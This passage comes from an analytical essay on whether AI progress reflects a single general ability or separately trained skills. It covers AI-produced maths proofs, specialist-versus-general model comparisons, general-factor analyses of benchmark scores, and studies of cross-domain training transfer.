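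Buckmaster also suspects that OpenAI's people or agents knew the approach he and Alpöge were taking. OpenAI denies seeing their work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If their ideas reached the model, its proof would be weaker evidence of originality, though still strong evidence of technical skill.

### The 722 manuscripts

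A month later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same internal model. They are better evidence of breadth within mathematics because they cover algebra, geometry, logic and theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the results into 372 families. The ratio of about one family to eleven problems isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant and one family can contain several of them.

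About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about two days because of a sign error, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that it revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it.

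Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. One claim is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This follows from the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November, so the claim is true, but OpenAI's argument for it could still be wrong.

People contributed more to the Riemann proof than its length might suggest. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. According to Hindustan Times, Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Alpöge says he isn't yet an expert in those parts of the proof.

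Results in mathematics therefore support the view that general training can beat specialised design, but they are weaker evidence about other fields. OpenAI reports that its internal model did exceptionally well on benchmarks "including mathematics", but it gives no scores for anything else.

### Early results in medicine and finance

Researchers have made similar comparisons in medicine and finance. In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model adapted for medicine, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, reported a score of 90.2% for GPT-4 without extra medical training. They showed the model similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and took the most common answer from several attempts. In 2024,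 Google reached 91.1% with Med-Gemini, a medical version of a newer general model.

Google had also changed the underlying model, so the apparent switches in the lead between specialists and generalists may not be due to specialisation alone. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong et al., 2024) made a fairer comparison by testing medical language models against the general models they were built from. Extra medical training mostly didn't help, and often made the models worse. With three worked examples each, the medical version won 12% of the comparisons, tied 50% and lost 38%.

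In finance, Bloomberg trained its own model, BloombergGPT, on a roughly even mix of financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Xianzhi Li and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4. GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of a set of questions about company reports, while BloombergGPT answered 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies.

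All of these models are now obsolete, and a new comparison would be harder to interpret. Developers of general-purpose models have since paid doctors and finance professionals to write training tasks, so current general models have had a good deal of specialist training. If one beat a medical model today, the tasks written by doctors might be part of the reason.

### Protein structure, weather and chess

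A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to change together are often close to each other in the folded protein. DeepMind designed the network to pass information back and forth between this comparison and a table of how each pair of positions relates. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

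Zeming Lin and colleagues (2023), then at Meta, built ESMFold, which learned by filling in missing amino acids, much as a language model fills in missing words. A second network then used its output to predict the protein's shape. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, ESMFold scored 0.68 on the 2020 test proteins and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.85. On an easier set, they scored 0.83 and 0.88. ESMFold was much faster, but it too was a specialised system, since it had learned only from proteins.

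In weather forecasting, the main early comparisons were between specialised AI and physics-based forecasting. Remi Lam and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind trained GraphCast on about four decades of weather records, and it beat the European weather centre's main forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast divides the globe into about a million points and tracks 227 quantities at each, so one snapshot of the weather contains about 236 million numbers. At three word fragments per number, a written snapshot would take about 700 million fragments, and a language model that can process a million at a time could take in less than 1% of it at once.

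Chess allows a more direct comparison. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament between general-purpose models in August 2025, and Magnus Carlsen guessed that it played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Stockfish, a free chess program, has a rating of around 3,600 on lists for computers. The expected score of the weaker player is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}},$$

where $D$ is the difference in ratings. A difference of 2,400 gives the weaker player about one point per million games. Ratings for people and computers aren't strictly comparable, and the formula isn't reliable for gaps this large, but o3 clearly had no chance.

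None of these comparisons includes a general-purpose model from 2026, and a newer model may play much better chess than o3 did. The belief that specialised systems are still ahead in late 2026 therefore depends largely on the reasons they won these comparisons. Those reasons still seem to apply to proteins and weather.

### What decides the outcome

The cases differ in several ways that might explain the results:

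| Field | Form of the data | Automatic check on answers | Design made for the field | Ahead in these comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Text and symbols | Yes, for formal proofs and definite answers | Not needed | General-purpose models |
| Medical and financial questions | Text | Yes, for exam questions | Not needed | Mostly general-purpose models |
| Protein structure | Sequences and positions in space | Yes, against laboratory measurements | Helps a lot | Specialised systems |
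| Weather | Very large grids of numbers | Yes, against later weather | Helps a lot | Specialised systems |
| Chess | Short text | Yes | Fast search helps a lot | Specialised systems |

Automatic checks are available in every row, so they can't explain which kind of system wins. They help explain why AI became so good at most of these things, because developers can use them to train either kind of system. The checks are also incomplete. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but someone has to check that the statement is the one people care about. Volunteers did this for the Riemann Hypothesis with two independent tools, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

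The form of the data helps explain why general models do better in some fields and specialised models in others. A general-purpose model learns from a large amount of text about mathematics and medicine before anyone trains it specifically for either, and a small specialist model can't easily make up for not having that training. Text about proteins is much less useful for predicting the position of every atom in a protein. The best data for that task are measurements, and a network designed around them can use them far more efficiently than a general-purpose model can.

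Chess fits this explanation less well, because people can write a whole game in a few lines of text. Architecture isn't an absolute barrier either. Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024) at DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to imitate Stockfish's judgements. Without searching ahead, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. A developer could therefore probably train a general model to play chess much better, but has little commercial reason to do so because Stockfish is free, runs on a phone and examines millions of positions a second.

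Chess is therefore weak evidence that general models lack some deep ability, but it counts against the idea that they automatically become excellent at everything. It weakly supports the contingent explanation, in which developers have to work on each skill separately. Mathematics is harder to assign to either side, because general-purpose models became good at it without a special design, but developers also gave them an enormous amount of mathematical practice.

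### General models that use specialised tools

A general model doesn't need to play chess well if it can run Stockfish. It can also send a protein sequence to AlphaFold, read a forecast from GraphCast or check its own proof in Lean. The internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof could run code and search a stored copy of the internet, and Astra then wrote and checked the Lean version in another 17 hours. AlphaProof was special because it worked constantly with Lean, which general models can now use as a tool.

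AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, has the combination built in. A language model proposes programs, a scoring program tests them, and the language model tries to improve on the best ones. By late May 2025, mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems, slightly improving on the best known solution to 23 and matching it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The method works only for problems where someone can write a scoring program.

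Andres Bran and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools in a system called ChemCrow. The system planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts. On difficult tasks, chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 alone. But when GPT-4 graded the answers, it couldn't distinguish clearly wrong ones from ChemCrow's.

A good argument for counting such a combination as general is that we judge people by what they can do with their tools. Nobody expects a meteorologist to forecast the weather by hand. Someone paying for the work also has no reason to care which part of the system did it. And a model that can write software can make tools it wasn't given. If it can build a decent chess program when it needs one, its range includes chess in a useful sense.

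However, the combination can do only what its tools cover plus what the general model can do by itself. A system that only passed requests to a thousand excellent programs could score well in a thousand fields and fail in the next one. Drexler's services would have much the same problem if people had to do all the work of combining them. Tools also have limits that their users need to know. AlphaFold was designed to predict a protein's normal shape, and its developers warn that they haven't validated it for predicting the effect of a mutation, but it will still return a reliable-looking structure for the mutated sequence.

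A simple calculation shows how much depends on the general model. Suppose it has to choose the right tool, prepare the input and interpret the output, and gets each of these right 95% of the time. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds

$$0.95^3 \times 0.90 \approx 77\%$$

of the time. Making the tool 99% accurate raises this to 85%. Keeping the old tool and making the general model 99% reliable at each of its three steps raises it to 87%. Once the tools are good, the general model's mistakes cause most of the failures, and better specialised systems can't fix them.

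It seems reasonable to call a model and its specialised tools a general system if the model finds, runs and checks the tools itself, and can cope when no suitable tool exists. If engineers have to connect each tool and write instructions for using it, the generality comes largely from the engineers. Most current systems are somewhere between the two.

A good test would be to give a general-purpose model the raw measurements from a field that has no specialised system and have it build one. If the model regularly built systems as good as a team of specialists could, without their help, that would strongly favour the view that general AI is close, because the model could then extend its own abilities to new fields. If AI companies still needed a new AlphaFold team for every such field, that would favour the view that progress is a collection of separate skills, even if a general model could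 use those teams' systems well.

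## Whether one underlying ability explains AI test scores

A general model that could build its own specialised systems for new fields would seem to need a broad ability that applies to all of them. Researchers have looked for such an ability by studying how scores on different AI tests correlate, using methods psychologists developed for people.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called $g$, was responsible. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many cultures, and researchers have found something similar in dogs and orangutans. The cause is still disputed. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor would also appear if each test drew on many small, separate skills and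 the tests shared some of them.

This is close to the disagreement between the deep explanation of AI progress (one ability is rising) and the contingent one (developers pay for many abilities at once). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) connects the two disagreements by distinguishing a statistical $g$, which only summarises the scores, from a psychological $g$, which causes them. Thomson accepted the statistical $g$ but rejected the psychological one.

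### How principal component analysis works

The usual starting point is a table of correlations. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that one score predicts the other perfectly by a rising straight line, and a correlation of 0 means that there is no such relationship. For four tests that all correlate at $r$, the table is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & r & r & r \\ r & 1 & r & r \\ r & r & 1 & r \\ r & r & r & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

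Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It first rescales each test's scores to a variance of 1, so $K$ tests have a total variance of $K$. It then finds the weights that maximise the variance of the weighted sum, on condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The resulting sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

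If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, the best weights are all equal, at $1/\sqrt{K}$. The variance of the weighted sum is then the total of all the entries in the correlation table divided by $K$:

$$\frac{K + K(K-1)r}{K} = 1 + (K-1)r.$$

Dividing by the total variance gives the first component's share:

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}.$$

With four tests, the first component captures 92.5% of the variation in scores if the correlation between tests is 0.90, and 80% if it is 0.73. It would capture 25% even if the four tests were unrelated, because the first component always captures at least one test's worth of variation. A general factor therefore looks stronger when there are fewer tests. At a correlation of 0.5, the first component's share is 62.5% for four tests but 54% for twelve.

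Factor analysis, a related method, is designed to separate the variation that the tests share from the variation specific to each one. It usually attributes less of the total variation to the general factor than principal component analysis would, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

### General factors in AI scores

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) is the most careful early study. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates to leave 591, and compared these on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people.

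The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, one for each kind of test, but that model failed. A model with only a general factor also fitted poorly. The model that worked had a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. They added one of those links after seeing where the fit was poor.

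They suggest that AI's general factor may look stronger partly because AI tests are more reliable. A model doesn't get tired, so it can answer thousands of questions. The tests were also less varied than a full human intelligence test. None covered spatial ability, for example, and several consisted of questions from the same large benchmark.

Even so, the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. Each set had about 50 questions or fewer, and the average score on both was not far above chance. A low correlation can therefore occur because a test is short or set at the wrong difficulty, even when the tests don't require different abilities.

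Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 leaderboard models. They compared six possible structures, including one in which each benchmark measured a separate, unrelated ability and one in which a single ability explained everything. A structure with both a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark did well on every measure. It was as good as the separate-abilities structure at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in held-out data, and much better at explaining why the benchmarks correlated. The single-ability structure was somewhat worse at predicting the answers.

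These samples are less informative than their size suggests. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are slightly altered, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. The scores of such closely related models are not independent evidence of how abilities correlate.

Epoch AI looked at better-known models and harder benchmarks. Across 15 benchmarks, the median rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models, was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for those in different fields. So models' rankings on a mathematics test predict their rankings in coding nearly as well as their rankings on another mathematics test.

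Epoch AI's principal component analysis gives a weaker general factor, with the first component explaining about half the variance in scores. Its largest weights are all positive and similar in size, as we would expect of a general factor. The second component is the Claude pattern, which separates models that do well on computer tasks from those that do well on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which could affect both components.

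| Analysis | Models | General factor's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 12 tests | 591 | 66% |
| Epoch AI, benchmarks created since 2023 | Those with at least 8 scores | About 50% |
| Krakauer, 5 tests | 19 | 90% |
| Krakauer, 5 tests, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 77% |

With many tests, the formula above gives a share close to $r$, so Epoch AI's 50% corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.5, roughly the same as for humans. AI's general factor may therefore be unusually strong only on fairly narrow sets of tests.

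### Whether the general factor is declining

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the general factor strengthened until early 2024 and has since weakened as developers specialised. If he is right, that would be good evidence for the contingent explanation, because separate abilities should become less correlated once developers stop improving them all in the same way.

He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, covering February 2019 to December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so his main analyses use far fewer models and tests. The decline appears when he divides the models into periods and analyses four tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

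| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The shares for the two middle periods almost exactly match what the formula gives for those average correlations, so most of the argument depends on whether the correlations really fell.

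The 64% figure can't show that they did, because it comes from only four models. By the usual method, a correlation of 0.43 between two tests taken by four models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.91 to 0.98. In an appendix, Krakauer shuffled the scores on each test at random to remove any real relationship between them. With seven models, the first component still captured 64% or more of the variance in one in twenty shuffles. He acknowledges that the last period has too few models for this check. Its 64% is therefore compatible with a very strong general factor and with none at all.

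The last period has so few models because developers stop reporting scores on old tests once models do well on them. Models from that period often lack a result for at least one of the four tests.

The comparison between the two middle periods is better but still weak. For a single pair of tests, a fall from 0.90 with eight models to 0.73 with seven is less than one standard error. Averaging over six pairs helps only a little, because they all involve the same few models. On a set of five tests, the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer calls this a real divergence between models, but he doesn't test whether the fall could be due to chance.

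Correlations can also fall when models become more alike. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all the tests share, with variance $V$ across the models, and a part specific to that test, with variance 1. Any two tests then correlate at

$$r = \frac{V}{V+1}.$$

The correlation is 0.90 when $V$ is 9 and 0.73 when $V$ is 2.7. A 45% narrower spread of general ability among the models would therefore lower correlations by as much as Krakauer found, even if no model became more specialised.

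This could easily have happened. The earlier period lasted 13 months, compared with six for the later one, and included Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model in the five-test analysis. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, leaving less room for strong models to outscore the others. When every model scores above 90% on a test, ambiguous questions and luck can account for much of the remaining difference between models.

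Krakauer replies that the trend over time can't explain the decline, because models released within six months of each other show hardly any trend. This is a good defence of the later figure, but the earlier period was twice as long, so the trend may have inflated its 92%. His own correction for release dates supports this interpretation, because removing the trend from all 19 models gives 77%, the same as in the later period. He takes the match as a sign that the general factor has fallen to this level, but it might never have been much higher.

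His cumulative analysis, which adds the models in order of release, shows almost no decline in the first component's share. On four tests, the share stays above 90% throughout, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. As he says, including the early models could obscure a recent change, so this analysis doesn't settle the matter either.

### Rotation and apparent trade-offs

Krakauer considers it more important that adding the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to the five-test analysis rotates the weights in the first component by 6.4 degrees. He takes this as a sign that the meaning of general ability has changed. But the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the old and new weights are almost identical. Leaving DeepSeek V3 out of the full set of models moves the weights by nearly as much, which suggests that the rotation comes more from DeepSeek V3 being unusual than from a change between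 earlier and later models.

Krakauer also removes the first component and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative. He interprets them as trade-offs, in which a model that gains in one skill loses in another. Much of this pattern comes from the method. If every pair of tests is equally correlated, removing the first component forces each model's remaining scores to add up to zero, so a model that is above average on one test must be below average on others. For $K$ tests, the remaining correlations then average $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.25 for five tests, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

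The exceptions are two pairs that remain positively correlated: competition mathematics and hard science questions, at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53. Like Epoch AI's second component, these pairs could reflect real differences in what models are good at. But none of Krakauer's significance tests supports a second component.

His data therefore show a strong general factor but don't establish that it is declining. They also contain no models from 2026. Some later work treats the decline as better established than it is. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that the structure of AI abilities changed within the period studied. Reynolds calls the analysis preliminary and gives its use of only four benchmarks as the limitation, but its use of only four models is more serious.

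### Why separate skills would produce the same pattern

The formula $r = V/(V+1)$ doesn't identify what the shared part is. In the deep explanation, it is an ability inside the model, but it could also be the developer's budget. Suppose that training a model in one of four skills does nothing for the other three, and that each developer divides its money roughly equally among them. If total spending accounts for nine times as much of the variation in each skill as anything specific to that skill, the correlations between the skills will still be 0.90, and the first component will capture 92.5% of the variance.

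Release dates could have a similar effect. A study that gave mental tests to toddlers and adults would find a very strong general factor, mostly because adults are better at everything. AI studies often combine old and new models in a comparable way. One of the results Epoch AI compares covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

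Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each test in the five-test set. After he removed a straight-line trend over time, the correlations between tests were all still positive, averaging 0.71. So a model that was good at mathematics for its age also tended to be good at science and programming for its age. The general factor isn't just a result of comparing old models with new ones, but it could still reflect differences between rich and poor developers working at the same time.

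Models also learn from much the same internet text, and a larger collection of text will usually contain more law, more chemistry and more programming. Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) that every benchmark score mixes a model's capacity with its exposure to the material. A model may fail because it can't reason about a subject or because its training data didn't cover it. If some models have had more exposure to every subject, that alone can produce a general factor in the scores.

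Ilić and Gignac also ask whether they have measured intelligence or "achievement", a distinction similar to Chollet's between the ability to learn and skill.

Evidence on model size gives some support to the deep explanation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between general ability and the number of adjustable numbers in a model, although the gains diminished as models grew. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor increased with size much more consistently than ordinary benchmark scores did. Developers can make a model larger without choosing which skills to improve, so separate improvements to individual skills seem unlikely to explain this pattern. However, larger models also tend to absorb more of their training text, so exposure to that text could explain part of it.

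### Ability profiles

Lexin Zhou and colleagues examined what each test question requires, using ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), a set of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A language model rated every question on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention, understanding other minds and knowledge of particular subjects. People checked a sample of the ratings.

Each scale starts at 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability. On most of the knowledge scales, level 3 corresponds to secondary school and level 5 to graduate study. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, provided that the questions aren't harder in some other way. Each model therefore gets 18 scores instead of a single number.

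Suppose one model has level 5 in chemistry and level 2 in logical reasoning, and another has the reverse. They could have the same average score on a mixed benchmark, but the first would probably be better at naming compounds and the second at solving puzzles. Their average scores can't predict this difference. The ADeLe profiles predicted models' success on questions at least as well as the alternatives the researchers tried, and considerably more reliably on kinds of question left out when fitting the predictions.

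The profiles also suggest that different ways of improving a model strengthen different abilities. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Training models to reason at length before answering particularly improved their logical reasoning, ability to learn and form abstractions, and social understanding. Like the gains from targeted practice on slides and spreadsheets, this counts against the most extreme form of the deep explanation. But both ways of improving a model affected several scales at once, so the results don't support 18 entirely separate abilities either.

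Across the 21 models with profiles, the best scores rose in every broad group of abilities, mostly at a fairly steady rate. By the middle of 2024, the leading models had matched good 13- to 14-year-old students in every area where they could be compared. Later models passed level 5 in every group. This is some evidence that progress isn't confined to a few skills, at least on written tests.

However, some of this common rise may come from the scoring method. A question that makes level-5 demands on several abilities counts towards a model's score for each, so one correct answer can raise several scores. ADeLe also has no questions above level 5, which makes the strongest models' scores less certain. It gives models only text and no tools, and the 21 models include none of Anthropic's. Its profiles therefore can't show how models compare at operating a computer or completing a long project,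 the kinds of task on which Epoch AI's second component depends most.

### From tested fields to untested ones

A general factor describes differences between models, so it can't show that they all lack an ability. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 on long-term memory storage. If every model did, the scores would have no variance and no correlation with anything, and researchers would have to leave the test out. The general factor could then explain 100% of the differences on the other tests even though no model could remember work from the previous week.

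A general factor also does not imply high ability. Psychologists find $g$ among people of every ability level, and researchers could find an equally strong factor among very weak models.

Adding tests from more fields only partly solves the problem. Reynolds argues that "coverage and inferential reach aren't the same", and explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. That fits the theory that all emeralds are green, but it also fits the theory that all emeralds are "grue", meaning that those examined before some future date are green and the rest are blue. Both theories predict the observations made so far, so those observations can't show which theory is right.

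AI test results have the same problem in a less artificial form. Suppose a model passes tests in law, mathematics, programming and spatial reasoning. It may have a general ability, or it may do well only when the task is short, all the information comes at the start and the format resembles its training material. Both theories predict success on all four tests. A fifth test with the same features, in medicine for instance, wouldn't distinguish them, but a task in which the information changes halfway through might.

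Reynolds describes companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of invented information because the tools looked up real documents. When researchers tested such tools, they found false or unsupported claims in answers to more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds accepts that evidence can build up across studies, though someone could object that this standard would still rule out almost every general claim, since all scientific knowledge goes beyond the cases people have observed. If one study connects benchmark scores to real tasks, another connects those tasks to finished work, and both use comparable systems and conditions, together they can support conclusions about finished work from benchmark scores. Correlations between fields are also stronger evidence than a list of passed tests. But existing results don't yet support a claim as broad as "almost any intellectual task".

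### Data that would separate the two explanations

A benchmark of an unusual skill would help, provided that nobody had trained models on it. If scores on it still followed the general factor, the developer's spending on that skill couldn't be the reason. But developers keep their training data secret, which makes it hard to confirm that a benchmark meets this condition. Epoch AI also suspects that people pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, in which case the well-known ones may give a misleading picture.

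*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) comes fairly close to such a benchmark. It adapts three tests that psychologists use on people: completing visual patterns, searching boxes without repeating mistakes, and working out a card-sorting rule that changes without warning. Scores on these tests correlated with scores on standard benchmarks but also appeared to measure something different, as we would expect if a general ability exists alongside more specialised ones.

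The models' scores differed greatly between text and images. On one version of the box-searching task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers also described the same information in words. People's scores on this task did not differ significantly between text and images. So even a seemingly general ability, such as keeping track of where one has looked, can depend on how a model receives the information. But the study tested only ten models, and all three tests are well known enough that they may have appeared in training text.

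A larger version could use about 20 independently developed models. If an unusual skill had a true correlation of 0.7 with the general factor, that would usually be enough to rule out a correlation of 0.2. The models should come from the same few months, to limit the effect of release dates, but still vary widely in ability. The tasks should be hard enough that no model gets close to a perfect score.

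Developers could run a more decisive experiment by giving each of several copies of one model extra training in a different field, then testing every copy in all the fields. The copies would start with the same size, age and general training, so none of these could explain differences in their results. If training in programming raised programming scores by ten points and scores in law, accounting and planning by seven or eight, that would strongly support the deep explanation. If the other scores barely moved, that would support the contingent one. The test fields would have to include some for which the developer had never bought training tasks, because otherwise a small gain might only mean that the model was already close to its limit.

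Strong transfer would favour the view that general AI is close, because improvements would extend to jobs that no developer had prepared for. Weak transfer would favour the view that progress is a collection of separate skills, and the general factor would then mostly reflect how many of those skills developers had paid to improve. Transfer could also be strong between reasoning tasks but weak for memory or long projects. That would fit the ADeLe profiles and Epoch AI's second component better than either extreme, and would favour the view that general AI is coming but depends on progress on a few specific weaknesses.

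## Whether AI can handle and learn tasks it was not trained for

Several research groups have run small versions of that experiment, training copies of one model in different fields. Other researchers have tested trained models on unfamiliar games, or had them repeat a task many times to see whether they improve.

### Training in one field and testing in others

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with about 4 billion adjustable numbers. They gave it reinforcement learning on 5,000 examples from one of four fields, then tested it in all four. The logic examples describe islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the model has to work out who is who. Accuracy rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

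| Training field | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training the model on logic improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did. But only logic training made it good at logic, and only puzzle training made much difference to its performance on puzzles.

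These results give rough values for $t$, the benefit of practice in another field as a fraction of the benefit of practice in the field itself. It is $24.2/25.7 \approx 0.94$ for mathematics learned through logic, 0.33 for science learned through mathematics, and 0.12 for logic learned through mathematics. At the prices developers reported paying, buying tasks in the target field was cheaper whenever $t$ was below about 0.71. Of these three, only mathematics learned through logic was above that level, so a developer would usually do better to buy practice in each field it cared about.

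Some of the apparent transfer from mathematics to science may not be real, because the model may have learned how to give an answer rather than any science. Each question on the science test, GPQA, has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored about 10% before mathematics training, presumably because it often failed to state an answer in the required form. After the training it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing.

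Training in a new field can also damage old skills. A copy trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%. A copy trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8% on the science test. When Yang and colleagues trained a copy on science, then mathematics, then logic, it ended with 27%, 78% and 64% on the three tests. A copy trained on a mix of the same fields scored 40%, 80% and 95%. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will keep its earlier skills if they train it on one field after another.

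The type of training matters too. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics. They trained one by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and the other to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
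|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Conversation, instructions and similar, average of four | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the copy trained by imitation lost more than half of its score on conversation and similar tasks. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much less than imitation did. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already produces, whereas imitation pushes it towards text that another model wrote. They saw the same pattern in more than 20 existing models.

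### Bringing out old knowledge or adding new skills

A likely reason for the uneven transfer is that pretraining text covers some fields much more than others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested this idea using 3,000 training examples from each of six fields. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved after training in other fields. Performance in logic, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables improved little without training on those tasks. The first three fields are common in pretraining text, so Cheng and colleagues suggest that training in other fields brings out knowledge already acquired in pretraining.

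One way to check whether training adds new abilities is to give the original model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If the original model catches up with the trained one, training has mostly made existing solutions more likely. With 64 attempts at problems from a mathematics competition, the original 7-billion-parameter model did catch up. It did not catch up on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house, so training seems to have added something new there. But a 32-billion-parameter model kept its advantage from training in mathematics as well, so this difference between mathematics and puzzles did not hold for every model.

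Narrow training also helped little on the zebra puzzles. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six fields scored 39.4, while three comparable models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1.0 or less.

These results suggest that the deep and contingent explanations are each partly right. A general improvement in reasoning can help a model use what it has read about a field that pretraining covered well, as the deep explanation predicts, but developers have to supply practice in other fields, as the contingent explanation predicts. Law and accounting have enormous literatures, so they may be more like mathematics than like zebra puzzles. A company's internal procedures are unlikely to appear in the training text, so developers would probably have to supply practice on them.

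Training in other fields also helped much more with ordinary school mathematics and simple programs than with competition problems. When Cheng and colleagues trained the model only on harder mathematics problems, its score on one mathematics competition rose by 6.3 points, but its score on a test of simple programs fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

### From customer support to other office work

All of these models are small by current standards, and most of the tasks have short answers. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, GLM 4.6, on tasks closer to a job. Their environment simulates customer support at a fictional computer parts seller. It has more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and so on, and 23 tools for finding and changing them.

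A task might involve finding out why a customer's parts don't fit together, choosing a replacement and calculating the new price. Experts wrote the criteria for marking each task. GLM 4.6 went through 1,000 tasks once. Its success rates changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks at the same company, meeting every criterion | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Customer service for a different retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
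| Toolathlon: 108 long tasks using 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Using several software tools at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |

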